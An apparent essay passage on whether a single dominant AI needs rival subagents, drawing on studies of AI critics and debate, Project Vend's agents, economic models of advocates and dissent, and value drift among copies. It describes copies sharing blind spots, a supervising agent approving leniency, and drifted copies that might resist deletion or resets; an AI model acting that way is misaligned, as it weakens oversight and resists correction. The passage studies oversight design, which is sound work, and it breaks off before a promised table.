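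The critic helped in three of the five pairings. The judges scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong ones. This is good evidence that one copy can catch another's mistakes, at least where checking is easier than solving. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems could tell right solutions from wrong ones 76–91% of the time. But checking was easier than solving in all five pairings, so this can't explain why only three benefited.

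In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. One of these judges worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It treated the critic's opinion as testimony and summarised it. Adding an official critic could weaken a singleton's checking in the same way if everyone else assumes that the critic has done the checking.

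Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate for a solution did not close the gap either. The judge needed one independent check by an agent that was free to reject the solution. When the critics erred, they mostly approved faulty solutions rather than inventing faults in sound ones. One would expect this if the critic and the proposer shared some blind spots, although Elasky and colleagues did not test for that.

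Opposition may not be the best format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative in which two advisers work through their differences step by step and report what they agree on. In its tests, the weakest judges did better with this than with debate, by 6.3% on average, while stronger judges did slightly worse. The only advisers tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, come from different companies, so they probably had real differences to resolve. Identical copies might report agreement at once.

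### More arguments for the same belief

Researchers noticed early that groups of different models had an advantage in discussion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that using different underlying models was critical to the performance of ReConcile, a 2023 system in which several language models discuss a question. Those models are long out of date, but recent results suggest one way similarity between models can still do harm.

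In some experiments, Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven AI judges deliberate after a debate. In uniform panels, a minority judge with the right answer was more likely to give it up than a minority judge with the wrong answer was to correct it, even though the judges who started out right were more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed. Diversity did not solve the problem, since no method of combining AI judges significantly improved a group's accuracy. But if a singleton lets its copies talk until they agree, the one copy that noticed a problem could be persuaded to drop its objection.

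A singleton might order its copies to disagree. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) tested such an order on groups of five agents that all ran on the same model. Each group discussed a false claim as if it were settled, for example that eating only lemons can cure every cancer. After four turns, the agents received an authoritative correction, and Arman recorded whether the group then rejected the claim. In some runs, a monitor checked whether the replies had become too similar. If they had, it told the agents that they were agreeing too quickly and that each must name a distinct flaw or blind spot in the consensus.

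With one small model, GPT-4o-mini, the share of groups that recovered rose from 43.9% without this order to 61.6% with it. With another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share barely changed, from 27.1% to 26.1%. The order to dissent did make both models' replies more varied. Arman measured this by converting each reply into a point in a mathematical space where texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the points were more spread out after the order.

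The Gemini agents had found new arguments without changing their conclusion. One argued that lemons cure cancer by making the body alkaline, another credited their acidity, and others proposed different mechanisms. In a sample of the replies that followed the order, 94% of Gemini's defended the false claim in a new form and 2% gave it up. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 24% and 49%. Measuring only the variety of the arguments would have made both groups look open-minded.

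This sample was small, an AI model classified the replies, and neither model is close to the current frontier. The agents' starting instructions also encouraged them to elaborate on the claim, so Gemini may have persisted partly because it was following those instructions. The result still matters for a singleton, because its copies could likewise obey an order to disagree without questioning an assumption they share. They might dispute the dose of the carbon-eating organism, the release date and the choice of ocean, while all assuming that the organism cannot survive in cold water.

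Arman also gave five GPT-4o-mini agents permanent roles, including a sceptical contrarian and a specialist in empirical evidence. These groups recovered only 35.8% of the time, less often than groups without roles. With this model, giving the order to dissent at random moments helped about as much as using the monitor.

### Critics with the power to reject

Unlike debaters, who only try to persuade, appointed critics in some systems can stop the work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis with more than 50 specialised agents. A planner writes the criteria for success, and a user approves the plan before work starts. Other agents do the work, and separate critics check the code, the charts and the finished output against the criteria. Any critic can reject the work and send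 it back, and the others cannot outvote it. All the agents serve the same goal, but the designers push the planner towards completeness, the executor towards practicality and the critics towards correctness.

In 522 sessions with customers, the critics passed the work on the first attempt 130 times. They sent it back at least once in the other 392. Users accepted the final result in 351 of those and rejected it in 41, or 7.9% of all sessions. On a separate accounting task, the system found the right answer in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for a single model. The single model did worse when asked to check its own work, abandoning a correct answer in three of five trials.

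These figures probably overstate how well the system works, and all the researchers work for the company that owns it. A result that a user accepts may still be wrong. The researchers also count every session in which a critic objected as one that contained an error, but they could not measure how often critics rejected sound work. The designers ran the critics on models from different providers than the agents they checked, hoping to catch errors that models with shared training would miss, so the gain doesn't come from roles alone. A singleton that used only copies of one model would lack that difference.

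The system shows that separate agents can hold vetoes without bringing work to a halt, with about 39% overhead in the sessions that needed corrections. But each veto was narrow. The critics enforced criteria that someone else had written, and a rejection led to another attempt, not to a dispute over the plan. According to Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, the errors that got past every critic included correct work on a misunderstood request. Critics could not catch this kind of error by applying the criteria, because the criteria contained the misunderstanding.

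In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the supervisor and the subordinate did run on the same model. An AI agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff from a shop in the office lunchroom. It lost money in the first phase, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and control spending. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 at first and Sonnet 4.5 later.

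Cash talked like a strict manager, demanding a margin of at least 50% and telling Claudius to "execute with discipline". Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But when Claudius asked permission to treat a customer leniently, Cash approved about eight times as often as it refused. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which also cost the business money. Some nights, the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

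Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both were the same model, and suspects that training the model to be helpful made both agents too eager to please. This explanation is plausible, but the company did not test it by giving Cash's job to a different model. The ratio of approvals to refusals also doesn't prove that Cash was lax, since some requests may have been reasonable. Cash's task was to make the business succeed, so it had less reason to look for faults than a debater that wins by finding them.

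Requiring Claudius to follow procedures worked better than giving it a boss. It had to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either, and its promises became more realistic. Claudius could already do this research, and the procedure made it do so every time.

On another occasion, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign. Another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the deal. The agents could understand the objection once they heard it. They may even have known about the law, which many public sources describe, but neither had asked whether the contract was legal. A third copy told to look for legal problems might well have found this one.

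### Arguments inside a single mind

A singleton may not need to appoint critics if each of its copies already argues with itself. Irving and colleagues thought it plausible in 2018 that strong models would learn to challenge their own arguments without training in debate. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report that this has happened. They describe a study, co-written by two of them, of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Within those chains, the models produced exchanges between distinct perspectives, using each to question and correct the others, though developers had not trained them to do this. The conversational behaviour increased when training rewarded models only for accurate answers.

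Evans and colleagues say the study showed, by deliberately amplifying these internal debates, that they account for the models' advantage on hard problems. They conclude that intelligence is always social and that a single dominant mind is the wrong picture of the future. The finding could equally support the opposite view. If one model can generate useful opposition in its own reasoning and then settle on an answer, a unified agent can have some of the benefits of rivals without any risk of defection.

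But all the voices in such a debate come from one network with one training history. They can help it notice a slip or consider a neglected possibility, but none of them has seen evidence that the others lack. A model can therefore become more accurate without becoming a more independent reviewer of its copies' work. Kohli's panel of nine models was equivalent to slightly fewer independent reviewers when the models reasoned step by step. An appointed critic may also add less to a model that already raises the obvious objections itself.

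### What a loyal critic can find

Assigning agents to argue as rivals makes them look for errors they could recognise but would otherwise miss for lack of trying. Suppose a copy can recognise a share *a* of the flaws in the singleton's plans, it looks in the right place for a share *s* of those, and the judge accepts a share *j* of the objections it raises. The singleton then catches *a* × *s* × *j* of all flaws. If *a* is 0.8, *s* is 0.5 and *j* is 0.9, it catches 36%. Rewarding the copy for every flaw it finds might raise *s* to 0.95 and the share caught to 68%. Even a perfect search would catch only 72%, because the role doesn't change which flaws the copy can recognise or which objections the judge will accept.

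The error in the onion contract was a failure of search, as are many errors in plans that everybody likes. The false belief about cold water is a harder case. A copy that wins only by discrediting the plan has some reason to ask for a test in a cold tank, since a surprising result would let it win. But it shares the belief that the organism would die, so it expects no surprise and will try more promising objections first. It may eventually ask for the test if it has plenty of time and the test requires few resources, but it will not find a danger that depends on a process none of the copies has thought of.

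Another limit is that a judge that shared the singleton's goal would still rule for the carbon dioxide plan, however accurately a critic described the harvests it would ruin. The singleton could tell the judge to rule as though harvests mattered, but only if it had already considered that they might. If it then accepted the ruling as binding, part of the singleton would be blocking its own goal for the sake of a different one, and the rivalry would no longer be just role-play.

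## Do rivals need different goals, or only different beliefs?

A singleton would never have to risk containing a subagent with different goals if reviewers who disagreed with it only about the facts could expose every serious error. Three economic models of organisations whose members disagree help show how much a difference of belief can do by itself.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

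*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explained why a decision maker may do better with two partisans than with one neutral investigator. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model. A decision maker can keep the status quo or move away from it in one of two directions. There may be evidence for each direction, but finding it takes effort. She moves in a direction if the search turns up evidence for that direction only, and keeps the status quo if it turns up evidence for both or neither. Effort and evidence cannot be proved afterwards, so her contracts have to base rewards on the decision itself.

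Suppose the machine with the carbon-eating organism is deciding whether to raise or lower the dose. Searching for evidence on either side takes an investigator one unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. A neutral investigator gets a bonus whenever the dose changes. Its chance of the bonus is 40% if it searches one side and 48% if it searches both, because two opposite findings cancel out. The bonus must be at least 12.5 units to make the second search worthwhile, so the machine pays at least 6 units on average for 2 units of work. If each search succeeds at least half the time, no bonus is large enough, because the second search no longer makes a change more likely. A bonus for leaving the dose alone doesn't help, since the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

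One advocate could earn a bonus only if the dose goes up, and another only if it goes down. Each earns its bonus when it finds evidence and its opponent does not, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2 units is then enough to cover the effort of searching, and the machine pays an average total of 2 units for the same two searches.

The advocates here are rivals only because they are assigned opposing sides. They care about their bonuses and need no opinion about the dose, so the model gives no reason to build subagents with lasting goals of their own. The difficulty also arises only because the investigator would not search without pay. A copy that shares the machine's aims already wants the right dose, and a singleton that could inspect its copies' work might reward them directly for searching. *Partisan Advocates*, an article that extends the model, finds that agents who already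 favour one side are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially as opposing advocates. But a singleton would have little reason to risk their defection to save on bonuses.

Beniers and colleagues identify a further problem that would also affect assigned rivals. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other can at best restore the status quo, for which it gets nothing, so it stops searching. The decision maker can keep it searching by rewarding the status quo as well, but then the advocates sometimes collect a reward for no work. The decision maker can spend less on rewards if the advocates take turns, because the second advocate's reward can then depend on what the first one found. European governments often prepare budgets this way, with the spending ministries arguing for more money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. However, taking turns makes the decision slower or the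 search less thorough.

People behave much as models of this kind predict. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey had pairs of adversaries pay for public evidence to influence a decision maker. Only about 15% of the choices were mistakes. In their model, when evidence becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary gathers less and the other gathers more. A singleton that gave its critics less computing power than its planners would therefore get less evidence from the critics and more from the planners.

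### An adviser with the same goal and another opinion

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) comes closer to the question, because its adviser and decision maker have the same goals. They differ only in their priors, the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence. Each knows the other's prior but keeps their own. Che and Kartik also assume that the adviser is no cleverer or better informed than anyone else, so any benefit has to come from the adviser's incentives.

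As a numerical example of their model, suppose the machine's best guess for the right dose is 10, with a standard deviation of 1. The loss from a wrong dose is the square of its distance from the right one. An adviser can try to run a test whose error also has a standard deviation of 1, so if the machine got a reading, it would choose the dose halfway between that reading and 10.

An adviser that also expects 10 predicts an average loss of 1 without a test and 0.5 with one, so it values the test at 0.5. Another adviser expects 11, so it thinks the machine's guess is one unit too low and predicts an average loss of 2 without a test. After a test, it would choose the midpoint between the reading and 11, which is only half a unit above the machine's choice, so it predicts an average loss of 0.5 + 0.5², or 0.75. It therefore values the test at 1.25, two and a half times as much as the first adviser.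 In general, if the adviser's expectation differs from the machine's by *d*, the adviser values the test at 0.5 + 0.75*d*².

The extra value comes from the hope of persuading the machine. An agent that believes it is right expects a test to persuade others. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved a broad version of this in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. When two agents have different priors, each expects better evidence to move the other, on average, towards its own view.

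An adviser with a different goal has no such hope, because new facts won't change the machine's goal. Suppose the adviser agrees that the right dose is probably 10 but wants the machine to use one unit more than the right dose, whatever that turns out to be. It predicts a loss of 2 without a test and 1.5 with one, so the test is worth 0.5 to it, the same as to an adviser that fully agrees with the machine.

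So far, everyone has seen the test result. If only the adviser sees it, a disagreement gives the adviser a reason to hide some readings, though in this model it can't falsify them. On a reading of 9, the machine would choose 9.5, while the adviser that expects 11 would prefer 10. The adviser can get a dose close to 10 by claiming that the test failed. The machine anticipates this and lowers the dose a little whenever the adviser reports no reading, which gives the adviser another reason to obtain a result that it can show.

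The table below gives the model's solutions for these numbers. It uses the cost of effort from Che and Kartik's numerical example, in which a chance *p* of getting a result costs *p*²/(1 − *p*). The last column shows the reduction in the machine's average loss, by the machine's own estimate.

| Adviser | Chance of getting a result | Share of results it hides | Gain to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
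| Same belief and same goal | 18% | None | 0.09 |
| Expects 11, same goal | 36% | 39% | 0.14 |
| Same belief, wants half a unit too much | 21% | 40% | 0.08 |

The adviser with a different opinion hides two results in five but is still the most useful, because it gets a result twice as often. The adviser with a different goal hides about as much but works much less hard, so the machine would do better with a loyal copy. Che and Kartik prove that some small difference of opinion is always better than none. They find no such guarantee for a small difference of goals, and in their numerical example a difference of goals helps only when it is large.

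Belief and preference can also combine. An adviser that both expects a higher dose to be right and prefers one searches even harder. If it expects a higher dose to be right but slightly prefers lower ones, the two biases can cancel once the result is in. It then reports everything and still searches harder than a like-minded adviser.

Letting the adviser make the decision would lose much of this benefit. In the model, an adviser that can impose its opinion has less need to prove it, so it makes less effort. This complicates the case for letting a single dissenter stop a plan, which worked well against a shared blind spot. A reviewer that could block the organism on its opinion alone would have less reason to test it in a cold tank.

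A dissenter may know something the others don't. Che and Kartik left out this benefit, which matters most for catching shared errors. Park and Squintani (2024) study a leader who can consult an adviser with similar views, whose information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own, and a more biased adviser, whose information is independent or more precise. They find a trade-off between the two even when consulting an adviser has only small costs. A singleton's own copies resemble the first adviser. Belief divergence would lose much of its appeal if independent information came only with different goals, but the model doesn't require this. A subagent could share the singleton's goal and learn about the ocean from different instruments.

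### Dissent among those who carry out the plan

Different goals have a clearer use in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009). The paper models an organisation in which an informed decision maker picks projects and an implementer, who may be less informed, executes them. Each prefers some projects to others, and dissent means that their preferences differ.

Suppose a singleton's planners prefer dams, but the evidence about one valley favours a canal. If the builders also prefer dams, the planners can order one anyway. If the builders prefer canals, they will put less effort into a dam, so the planners have a reason to follow the evidence. Their orders also become more credible, because when planners order a dam from builders who dislike dams, the builders can infer that the evidence for it is good. But the builders still put less effort into it, and beyond some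 point worse execution outweighs the gain from choosing better projects.

This benefit depends on a mild form of defection. The builders restrain the planners because everyone expects the builders to work half-heartedly on a project they dislike. A construction company can tolerate a slow building site, but it is much harder for a singleton to tolerate half-hearted work on a planetary release that nobody can take back.

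These models can't show whether a singleton needs rivals with different goals, because they take its highest goal as given. Che and Kartik measure success by what the decision maker wants, so by definition nobody can improve on its goal. Landier and colleagues allow the boss to have poor taste in projects, but objective information can still reveal which project is better. The models do suggest that a singleton with the right goal gets most of what it needs from rivals who differ only in their beliefs.

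### Why differences of belief tend to disappear

Reasonable agents who talk to each other may not disagree for long. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem assumes that both people update their beliefs by the rules of probability, but it doesn't require them to show each other any evidence.

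Suppose two copies of the machine each give the organism a 50% chance of surviving in cold water. Each privately runs a test that is right 80% of the time. One test indicates survival and the other death, so the first copy now puts the chance of survival at 80% and the second at 20%. When they announce these figures, each can work out the other's result. The two results cancel, and both copies return to 50%.

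John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such agents will agree after a finite number of announcements if there are finitely many things each might have observed. But they can agree without using all their evidence. Suppose the organism survives if two of its genes are both on or both off, and dies otherwise. All four combinations are equally likely, and each copy has examined one gene. Whatever a copy saw, it will announce a 50% chance of survival. The copies agree immediately, although their two observations together would show whether the organism survives. A singleton therefore can't tell from its reviewers' agreement whether they have pooled what they know.

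Aumann's conclusion doesn't apply to people with different priors, such as Che and Kartik's adviser. Copies of one mind start with the same prior, so it does apply to them unless the singleton changes some of their priors on purpose. Even then, a thoughtful copy might not keep its new prior. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Hanson argued that agents who agree about where their priors came from should have the same priors. If a copy learned that the singleton had tossed a coin to decide whether to make it optimistic about the dose, it would have no reason to trust its optimism. The singleton could hide the coin toss, but then it would be deliberately misleading its own reviewer. Even if subagents did keep different priors, they might end the dispute by agreeing to give more influence to whichever predicted better.

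Existing AI agents are much worse at reaching agreement than Aumann's ideal reasoners. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents different evidence and a shared goal of finding a path through a six-by-six maze. Each agent had a map with about half the squares hidden, the two maps together showed the whole maze, and both agents had to approve every move. Most of the 32 models they tested did worse when paired with an identical copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps. In one dialogue between two copies of Grok 3, the first gave coordinates with the row before the column and the second assumed the reverse, so they were soon describing different mazes.

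The stronger models often began by fixing the notation and the starting square. When a stronger model wrote the opening messages and a weaker one took over, much of the gap closed. Newer models may have less trouble, but the result supports Hanson's reply to Shulman, since agents with the same goal and the same mind still failed to work together. Giving reviewers different evidence makes a singleton somewhat less coherent, even if none of them ever wants to defect.

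Agents can also agree too early. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated communities of scientists choosing between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist learned from their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone saw everyone else's results, an unlucky run of results could turn the whole community against the better treatment, after which nobody collected the data that would have corrected the mistake. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but settled on the better treatment more often.

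In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman used the history of stomach ulcers as an example. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in the stomach, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria caused ulcers, and the idea didn't recover until the 1980s. In his simulations, strong initial opinions protected a community, just as limited communication did, because stubborn scientists kept testing. When a community had both, it stayed divided for too long. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, for instance when the treatments are almost equally good and the data are scarce.

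The most serious errors of a singleton may well be hard in this sense, since easy ones would show up in ordinary tests. The singleton could keep its reviewers apart until each had followed its own line of evidence, and then let them talk. Their disagreement would need to last only as long as the investigation, whereas a difference in goals would continue afterward because sharing evidence doesn't remove it.

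### Agents told to hold different values

If agents that share a goal drift into agreement, a singleton might try telling some of its copies to care about something else. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested whether language models follow such an instruction. Three agents debated three policy options. Seven evaluators, each told to judge by one value, such as security, simplicity or performance, then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings.

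When the same model played all seven evaluators, they tended to choose the same option whatever value they had to apply. Sela then gave each evaluator a different small model, and a measure of how much their first choices clustered on one option fell from 70.9% to 46.1% on a question about child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% on one about housing. Sela contrasts this with an earlier study of debates about facts, in which mixing models did not reduce convergence. The suggested reason is that different models tend to converge when a question has a correct answer, but follow their own habits when it is about values.

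The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different tasks and models. Some of the new disagreement also didn't follow from the assigned values. Sela had a stronger model check whether each evaluator's reasoning followed from its value. Both sides' reasoning did so in only about half of the conflicts that the values should have produced. Of three evaluators told to put security first, one reliably chose established methods, while another, running on a model specialised for programming, often argued about performance instead.

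In an early version of the experiment, the evaluators read summaries of one another's criticisms before choosing again. They switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had supported at first. The models were small enough to run on a home computer, and a much stronger one might keep to its role. But the results suggest that differences between the models produced more disagreement than the instructions did. If a singleton ordered a copy to care about harvests, the copy might talk about harvests but rank the plans much as before.

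### Which difference exposes which error?

These results let us match errors to rivals more closely than a single scale of divergence does. The table gives the smallest difference a reviewer needs to expose each kind of error reliably.

| Error | What exposes it | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Repeating the work | None |
| Contradiction within the plan | Comparing its parts | None |
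| Flaw that nobody bothered to look for | A harder search | Opposed rewards or another opinion |
| False belief that also decides what gets tested | Independent evidence, or somebody who expects another result | Different beliefs |
| Mistaken goal | A standard outside the goal | Possibly different goals |

A colleague who only suspected that contracts to buy onions were illegal could have caught that flaw as well as an agent ordered to look for legal problems. Catching the false belief about cold water takes a reviewer who really doubts it, but that reviewer can have exactly the same goals as the machine and only has to keep doubting until somebody has filled the tank.

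The forgotten harvests are different. More evidence about the ocean or the crops would only make the copies' forecast of the famine more exact.

### Can reviewers notice that a shared goal is mistaken?

Copies that share a goal can detect a problem with it if it conflicts with something else they want. Suppose the machine has a target for carbon dioxide and a standing order to keep the cities fed. The copies can see that a plan meets the target but violates the order, even if none of them favours the cities. Their preferences might also be circular, so that they prefer a fast release to a slow one, a slow one to none, and none to a fast one. Any competent reviewer could detect this, because no plan can satisfy all three preferences.

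But consistency does not determine whether the copies should change the order or the target. They could remove the conflict by dropping the order to feed the cities as easily as by revising the target. A goal can also be consistent and still be terrible. If the machine's only goal is to meet the target, the famine creates no conflict.

Moral argument might do more, though philosophers disagree about how much. David Hume held that reason by itself cannot set our ultimate ends. Bernard Williams argued similarly that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from something they already care about. On this view, argument can help only if the copies already have some concern, however faint, for the people who will starve. A good argument could then show them that the concern applies here and that they have been ignoring it.

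Others think some ends are irrational even when they are consistent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those he will suffer on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. His preferences contain no contradiction, yet Parfit thought the man had a decisive reason to avoid the agony. If Parfit was right, copies of a very capable mind might realize that their goal is mistaken if they thought about it carefully enough.

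The copies would still have to act on what they saw. Bostrom has defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis could be true even if there are moral facts. A machine might understand that the famine is wrong without this ever affecting what it does, as a historian can understand the rules of a religion without following them. A singleton that relied on moral argument would be assuming both that its copies could recognise the right answer and that they would then act on it. There is little evidence on either point for minds unlike ours.

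Outside evidence can correct a goal only if the goal refers to something outside itself. A machine that wants a certain concentration of carbon dioxide will learn from a protest only that some people are unhappy. If it wants whatever its makers meant, it can treat the same protest as evidence about its goal. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that they meant to protect the harvests, and that a protest is 50 times as likely if they did than if they didn't. After the protest, the chance rises to about 34%, which should be enough to delay a release that nobody can reverse. Similarly, in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), a machine that is unsure what a person wants can have a reason to let that person switch it off.

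If the goal is to do what the makers meant, a mistake about the harvests becomes a false belief about the makers, and a difference of belief is enough to expose it. One copy might think the makers cared only about the climate, while another thinks they took food for granted and never thought to mention it. Because they share this goal, the copies can argue, ask the makers if any are still alive, and accept the answer.

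The method can still fail. If the machine assigns zero probability to the idea that harvests mattered, no protest can raise that probability. The makers may also have been wrong. They might have knowingly accepted a famine among people they didn't care about, and a copy that correctly discovered this would approve the plan. The machine could instead aim for what all the inhabitants could accept, but somebody would have to decide who counts as an inhabitant and what counts as acceptance, and the copies would also share any mistake in that decision.

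A subagent that cares about harvests for their own sake would object in all these cases, without having to work out what the makers meant or win an argument about ethics. But its objection doesn't prove that the singleton's goal is wrong, because it would also object to a plan that saved a billion lives but caused one bad harvest. Somebody still has to weigh the objection, and a judge with the singleton's goal would dismiss it. To make the objection count, the singleton would have to give the subagent some power over plans the singleton thinks are good, and a singleton that cares only about carbon dioxide would have no reason to do that.

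## Do long-running copies drift apart, and can the drift be controlled?

A machine that cares only about carbon dioxide has no reason to build a reviewer that cares about harvests, but it could get one by accident. Copies that start out identical change as they work, and some of the changes may affect their goals. Unplanned change in an agent's goals, whether through experience, learning or selection, is called value drift. If drift reliably produced good critics, a singleton wouldn't have to design any. But it would also have subagents whose aims it had not chosen and might not know about.

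### Why identical copies come to differ

Error-correcting codes can keep stored values intact for a very long time. But *AGI and Lock-in*, a Forethought report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, points out that these codes guarantee only that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly. They can't prevent changes that result from running a program correctly, such as the changes a mind makes to itself when it learns. The report allows that an artificial mind might store its goals separately from its other knowledge, for example as an explicit formula for scoring outcomes, so that learning new facts would leave the goals alone. But human values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and if artificial minds are similar, any lesson might shift their goals a little.

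Even a goal stored in a separate file depends on concepts outside that file. Suppose two copies have the same written goal, to keep the inhabitants healthy. One runs hospitals for ten years and comes to treat health as the absence of disease, while the other trains athletes and comes to treat it as physical ability. The copies now pursue different goals, although neither file has changed.

Experience alone can change how language-model agents behave, because an agent often keeps notes about past events and reads them before it acts, while the underlying model stays fixed. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave fifty agents the same model but different written personas, and let them talk freely on three simulated social platforms. When they gave an agent another agent's memories, its measured behaviour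 moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Swapping the personas had a slightly smaller effect. The comparison covered only twenty pairs and measured behaviour rather than final goals, but it suggests that two copies with the same model and persona could act quite differently because of what each had recorded.

Agents can also apply lessons to tasks where they don't belong. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as thrift, impatience or a taste for risk in agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks to which those preferences did not apply. The preferences affected the settings the agents chose for their software tools in all eight models tested. The settings got worse at a rate of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. Similarly, a copy that learned thrift while running a warehouse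 might skimp on safety tests in its next job.

Specialisation can change a copy more deeply, because it may involve retraining the model. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) describes models that were trained further on texts from different fields and came to differ in style, reasoning and approach to problems. A singleton that trained one copy in law and another in oceanography would want them to know different things, but it might also get unintended differences in temperament.

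A singleton might not notice in meetings that its copies have drifted apart. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The texts each agent wrote on its own initiative became easier to tell apart from the others', but the agents continued to sound alike in their shared chat. The six agents ran on four models, and the researchers changed the system during the run, so experience may not explain all of the difference. The measure tracked what the agents wrote about, which need not reflect what they wanted.

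### Deleting copies before they change

In a 2010 paper, Shulman proposed a way to prevent such changes from building up in whole brain emulations, which are computer programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. An organisation would save the state of a trusted emulation and test copies of it thoroughly, with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. It would then start a fresh copy for each short job and delete that copy when the job was done. Shulman calls a group whose members accept this treatment a superorganism. He imagined such copies staffing a whole army, police force or bureaucracy, all with the same loyalties.

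The method would also have economic advantages. People work much better when they are rested and interested, so an organisation could save an emulation at its best moment and use that state for every job. Shulman estimates that this might increase output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour.

A reset replaces a running copy with a fresh copy of an earlier, tested state, so the copies would have to accept deletion. Shulman suggests that some would accept it as soldiers accept death for a cause. Others might share Parfit's view that survival matters only as psychological continuity, which would make replacement by a copy saved last night little worse than forgetting an evening. An artificial mind designed without a wish to survive might need no persuading. But the willingness to be deleted could also drift. A copy that came to value its own future would have a reason to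 resist, so each reset has to come before the copy has changed very much.

A simple model shows how much resets can achieve. Treat a copy's goal as a position on a line, and suppose that it moves each day by a random amount with an average of zero and a variance of *v*. If the daily steps are independent, their variances add, so after *t* days the copy's mean squared distance from its starting point is *vt*. A second copy moves independently in the same way. The mean squared gap between the two is therefore

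*vt* + *vt* = 2*vt*.

If the singleton resets both copies every *T* days, the gap returns to zero each time, and its mean square never exceeds 2*vT*, however long the copies run. With *v* = 0.01, two copies left alone for 100 days have a mean squared gap of 2, or a typical distance of about 1.4. Resetting them every ten days keeps the mean squared gap to at most 0.2, or a typical distance of about 0.45.

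This model should measure days by the copy's own experience. A copy that ran a thousand times as fast as a person would live through almost three years in a single calendar day, so even daily resets would leave it plenty of time to change. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects such minds to change much faster than people in every respect. Allowing for that speed, he sees no reason for their cultures to naturally drift at a very different rate from ours. His argument assumes that they inherit human habits, including our admiration for people who change society's norms, so it may not apply to minds of an entirely new design.

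In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that short-lived copies may greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge into one mind that has all their adaptations. The singleton could use the copy that performs best on average, but that copy may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. He also doubts that anyone can easily separate a large mind's values from its other parts, and warns that finding and removing differences in values might take considerable resources. As evidence, he notes that values are more uniform within a brain or a firm than across a species or a nation. He thinks contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits of cooperation without so much uniformity.

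If a job takes 20 days to learn and the singleton resets its workers every 30 days to a state from before their training, they spend two-thirds of their time learning. Shulman proposes saving a copy's state once it has learned the job and starting later copies from that state. But the saved state then includes any drift that happened during training. If two copies each train for *L* days in different jobs and then return to their own trained states every *T* days, the limit on their mean squared gap rises from 2*vT* to 2*v*(*L* + *T*). In research, each generation has to build on what the last one learned, so after *k* rounds of training the limit is 2*v*(*kL* + *T*), which grows for as long as the research continues.

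Resets can therefore keep random drift within a fixed limit only in work that the singleton already knows how to do. The singleton might avoid part of the problem by having each researcher write a report for a fresh copy to read, which would pass on the findings without the researcher's whole state of mind. But some skills are hard to put into writing, and a report can also pass on drift.

### When copies drift in the same direction

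In the random walk, nothing pushes the copies in any particular direction. Suppose instead that the same pressure, such as constant requests for leniency, moves every copy's goal by 0.02 a day on top of the random steps. After 100 days, the pressure has moved every copy's goal by 2 units. The table compares this with purely random drift, using the same *v* as before. All figures are mean squares.

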